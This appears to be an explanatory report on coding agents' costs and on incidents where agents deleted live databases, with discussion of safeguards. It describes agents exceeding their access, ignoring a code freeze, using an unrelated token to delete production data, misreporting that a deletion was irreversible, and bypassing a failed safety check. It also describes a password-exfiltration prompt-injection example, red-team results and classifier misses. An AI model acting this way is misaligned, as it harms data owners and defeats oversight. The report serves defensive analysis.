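A cloud agent can run for hours without wasting anyone's time, as long as it doesn't stop to ask for something. If it asks at 6:10 p.m. whether it may install a library, and the developer sees the question at 9 the next morning, the run loses almost 15 hours and the provider's cache will have expired long before. Ma explains that a developer can see when a local agent is waiting for permission, but a cloud agent may wait for hours before anyone checks. Cursor therefore tells its cloud agents to decide more for themselves.

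Letting the agent guess is sensible when a wrong guess wastes only a run and a review, or $35 in the earlier example. It is a bad idea if the agent might delete customer data. A team can avoid much of the delay by having the agent ask its questions before the developer leaves, and by approving in advance routine actions such as installing common libraries.

Developers can also run several agents at once while they wait, which is easier in the cloud than on a laptop. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike blames cloud agents for much of the recent concern about costs.

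One person can use only as many runs as they have time to review. If each run takes an hour and each review takes 20 minutes, four agents keep one reviewer fully occupied with three changes an hour. A fifth agent would only make finished work wait longer. Cognition allows up to ten sessions at once on its individual plans, more than one person could keep up with at that rate. If each run took ten minutes instead, two agents would be enough to keep the reviewer busy, but the reviewer would still finish only three changes an hour.

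Running several attempts at the same task in parallel can save a developer from waiting for a second try, but the attempts have to raise acceptance a lot to pay for themselves. If tests pick the best attempt, four $5 runs and one $30 review cost $50. A single run costs $58 per accepted change at 60% acceptance, so the company would have to accept the chosen attempt at least 86% of the time to spend less.

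## What damage have coding agents done to live systems, and what limits it?

Coding agents have deleted live databases and, according to a disputed report, caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). In the two best-documented deletions, the owners eventually got their data back. In each case, the agent had access that its task didn't need. Removing that access protects systems better than telling an agent to be careful or asking a person to approve every command.

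### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building a front end for a database of business contacts. He used the agent of Replit, which both writes and hosts apps. Lemkin then declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, but the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

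The freeze was only an instruction and did not block the agent's access to the database. According to SaaStr, Replit apps at the time used a single database for testing and live customer data, so an agent that could test the app could also destroy its data. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for the two uses. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database.

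The agent also told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also restores the database. Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. After an accident like this, the owner should check the documentation or call the hosting company before accepting that the data is lost.

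### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the product for testing. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent deleted the production volume with a single request, in nine seconds.

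The volume's own backups disappeared with it, so PocketOS restored the newest backup Crane could still recover, which was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane reported on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, although Crane's post makes the loss look permanent.

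In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane on the sequence of events but disputes some other points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. These limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do there, so a token for changing production domains could probably still have deleted the production volume. Abdelwahab also says that Railway keeps off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

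Crane also blames Cursor, because its documentation advertised guardrails against destructive actions. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. But written rules easily miss cases, and the one the agent later quoted was about git, the system that tracks versions of code, and didn't mention storage at a hosting company.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such explanations afterwards from the text of the run.

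### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with an outage at AWS. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that shows customers their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours.

Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the incident affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. AWS called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. But in its statement, Amazon didn't address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

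Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* explains that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Either narrower permissions or a more cautious choice by Kiro would have prevented the outage, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to call the cause. Amazon's remedies include mandatory peer review for access to production, which would also restrain a careless engineer.

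The Financial Times' sources described a second disruption, which The Decoder says involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon also said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an internal incident.

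Amazon has also disputed reports that AI-written code caused several outages of its shopping site. It says none of the outages involved AI-written code, but in one case an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

### Cases since then

Newer models still make these mistakes. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). Prisma, which makes database tools, lists other cases, including an agent that deleted 87 tables after a warning about the database's structure. Another agent deleted a database at Amazon along with its snapshots, the saved copies its owner would have needed to restore it.

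SC Media UK reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files because it mishandled Windows junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another (*AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*). The most expensive loss may be a TV show's entire edit, which an unsupervised AI agent with access to the production server reportedly deleted weeks before release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*), though it may not have been a coding agent.

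The large outages of November 2026 seem to have had causes other than coding agents. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages at the National Security Agency and several banks to botched security patches, made in a rush that began because AI was finding so many flaws (Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*). Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its own outage that month (Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*).

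### What the incidents have in common

| Weakness | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access wider than the task | The agent could change live data during a freeze | A token for web domains could delete storage | The operator's role was broader than expected |
| Test and live systems not separated | One database served both | Separate environments, but one token reached both | Not reported |
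| An instruction where a block was needed | Code freeze | Rule against destructive commands | Two-person approval that didn't prevent the change |
| Backups within the agent's reach | No, Replit recovered the data | The customer's own, but not Railway's off-site copies | Not reported |

A person could have caused any of the three losses. Anyone with PocketOS's token could have sent the same request, an engineer with Kiro's role could have deleted the environment, and someone testing a Replit app could have deleted live records by mistake. Amazon is right that such weaknesses existed before AI.

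But a person would have been less likely to take some of these steps. A developer whose credential failed would probably have asked a colleague for a new one before searching unrelated files for another token. Railway also protected people better than programs. It delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours and let users cancel them, but it immediately carried out deletions made through its API, which scripts and agents use.

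Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar behavior in the company's own incident log. After a login error, one agent began searching settings files for other tokens. Another agent, told to "clean up old branches", tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. When a safety check failed before a release, a third agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic distinguishes between agents that take more initiative than the user would approve and agents that misjudge what an action will affect, and the PocketOS agent seems to have done both.

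### Malicious text that redirects an agent

An attacker can also make an agent do damage by planting instructions in something it reads, which is called prompt injection. This can work because the model receives the developer's request and everything the agent reads as one text, and doesn't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. Suppose a stranger reports a due-date bug in the invoice software and hides an instruction in the report to send the settings file, which contains the company's passwords, to a web address "for validation". If the agent complies, the attacker gets the passwords without breaking into anything. The instruction could also be in a library's documentation or a comment in its code.

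Claude Code has two defenses against this in auto mode, where automatic checks replace most requests for the developer's permission. The first scans what a tool returns and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. The second is a classifier, a separate model that checks potentially harmful actions before the harness carries them out. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files the agent has read or the agent's explanations, so neither can influence its decision. In the invoice example, it would receive a request to fix due dates followed by an attempt to send passwords to an unknown address.

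Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these defenses with 72 planted attacks, each tried ten times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with its automatic reviewer on and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI updated the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

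The test shows little about how much auto mode contributes, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without it. The 72 failed attacks are also too few to rule out a success rate of about 4% for similar attacks. A company should therefore assume that an attack will occasionally succeed, and limit what a redirected agent can reach, for example by blocking access to passwords that it could otherwise send out.

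### Approving without reading

One safeguard is to ask a person before each risky command. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they look more closely at a whole plan than at another routine command.

For an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company, and they knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

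Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and an engineer responsible for a live database might read more carefully. But low stakes can't easily explain why the testers got worse during a session, because the stakes stayed the same. Anthropic also has an interest in this result, since it benefits when customers let Claude work for longer without interruption.

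A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or disabled approval prompts for shell commands.

The classifier is less reliable when the danger is less obvious. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in real employee sessions, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's shared history.

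False alarms occurred on 0.4% of harmless tool calls, so a run with 500 such calls would have about two. The agent normally has to make one more attempt after each. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Which safeguards would have helped

Running the agent on a separate machine protects the developer's own files. It wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database if that machine had also held the Railway token, because the agent deleted the data over the internet. Anthropic notes that isolation also takes work to maintain, because each new ability needs configuring, and that anything requiring network access weakens it.

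Network limits let an agent contact only approved addresses. A list without Railway's API would have blocked the PocketOS deletion. But developers have to keep adding the sites their agents need for libraries and documentation, and an agent can still leak data through an approved site. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, the kind of site a software company may well have to approve.

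Narrow, short-lived credentials address the problem more directly. Railway's newer connection for agents has the user log in through a browser and choose which projects to share. It then issues tokens that soon expire and never leaves one on disk for an agent to find. This takes more setup than one powerful token, and it can't prevent accidents when the task itself requires risky permissions, such as permission to change the structure of a live database.

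Those tasks need human approval for irreversible actions but not for others, so that people don't have to read dozens of requests a day. Crane argues that an agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself. One of Crane's own suggestions, typing the name of the volume, would fail that test because an agent can type it too. A message to an engineer's phone would work better, though a run that asks at midnight may then wait until morning.

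Making fewer actions irreversible also limits the damage. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through its API as well, as a staff member confirms in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. With that delay, PocketOS would have had a short outage instead of a weekend without its data. Railway has to store deleted volumes for two more days. The delay protects only whole volumes, so it doesn't help when an agent deletes individual records or overwrites prices.

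Prisma has gone further by removing the database reset command in version 8 of its software. An agent with enough permissions could still delete the tables another way, so this works best when the agent's credentials also limit what it can do.

A staged release limits the harm from a faulty change. The invoice company could apply its new late fees to 1% of customers first, and a few complaints about €12 fees that should have been €10 would reveal the tax mistake before everyone else got a bill. This takes days, and somebody has to watch for problems. A staged release can't protect a database that all customers share, because deleting it affects all of them at once.

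Backups are the last protection, and they should be in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't access. PocketOS found out how old its newest usable backup was only when it needed to restore its data, although Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. A team that regularly restores a backup to a spare system will discover missing or outdated backups earlier and learn how long restoring takes. These tests take storage and some hours of work, and restoring from even a perfect daily backup can lose up to a day of data.

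### How often does this happen?

Nobody has published a reliable rate of damage by coding agents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if these came from a million runs, or about one in 5 million if they came from a billion. Many companies have good reason to keep such accidents quiet, so the true number of cases is probably higher.

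Surveys of companies have a similar limitation. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organizations had experienced outages because of AI code. That figure mostly reflects faults in finished code rather than agents acting on live systems. It also includes any organization that had a single outage, even if it merged thousands of changes.

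Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions there were in total. If its systems had flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have been slightly more common per session in auto mode. Users may also choose auto mode for different kinds of work.

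At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode refuses at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could explain it. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, so a session with 26 such calls would have a 10% chance of at least one refusal even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

A company can estimate how often its agents cause damage from its own runs, but it needs a lot of them. After 3,000 runs without damage, it can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000 runs. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a company with 1,000 runs a day would still have an incident about every 100 days.
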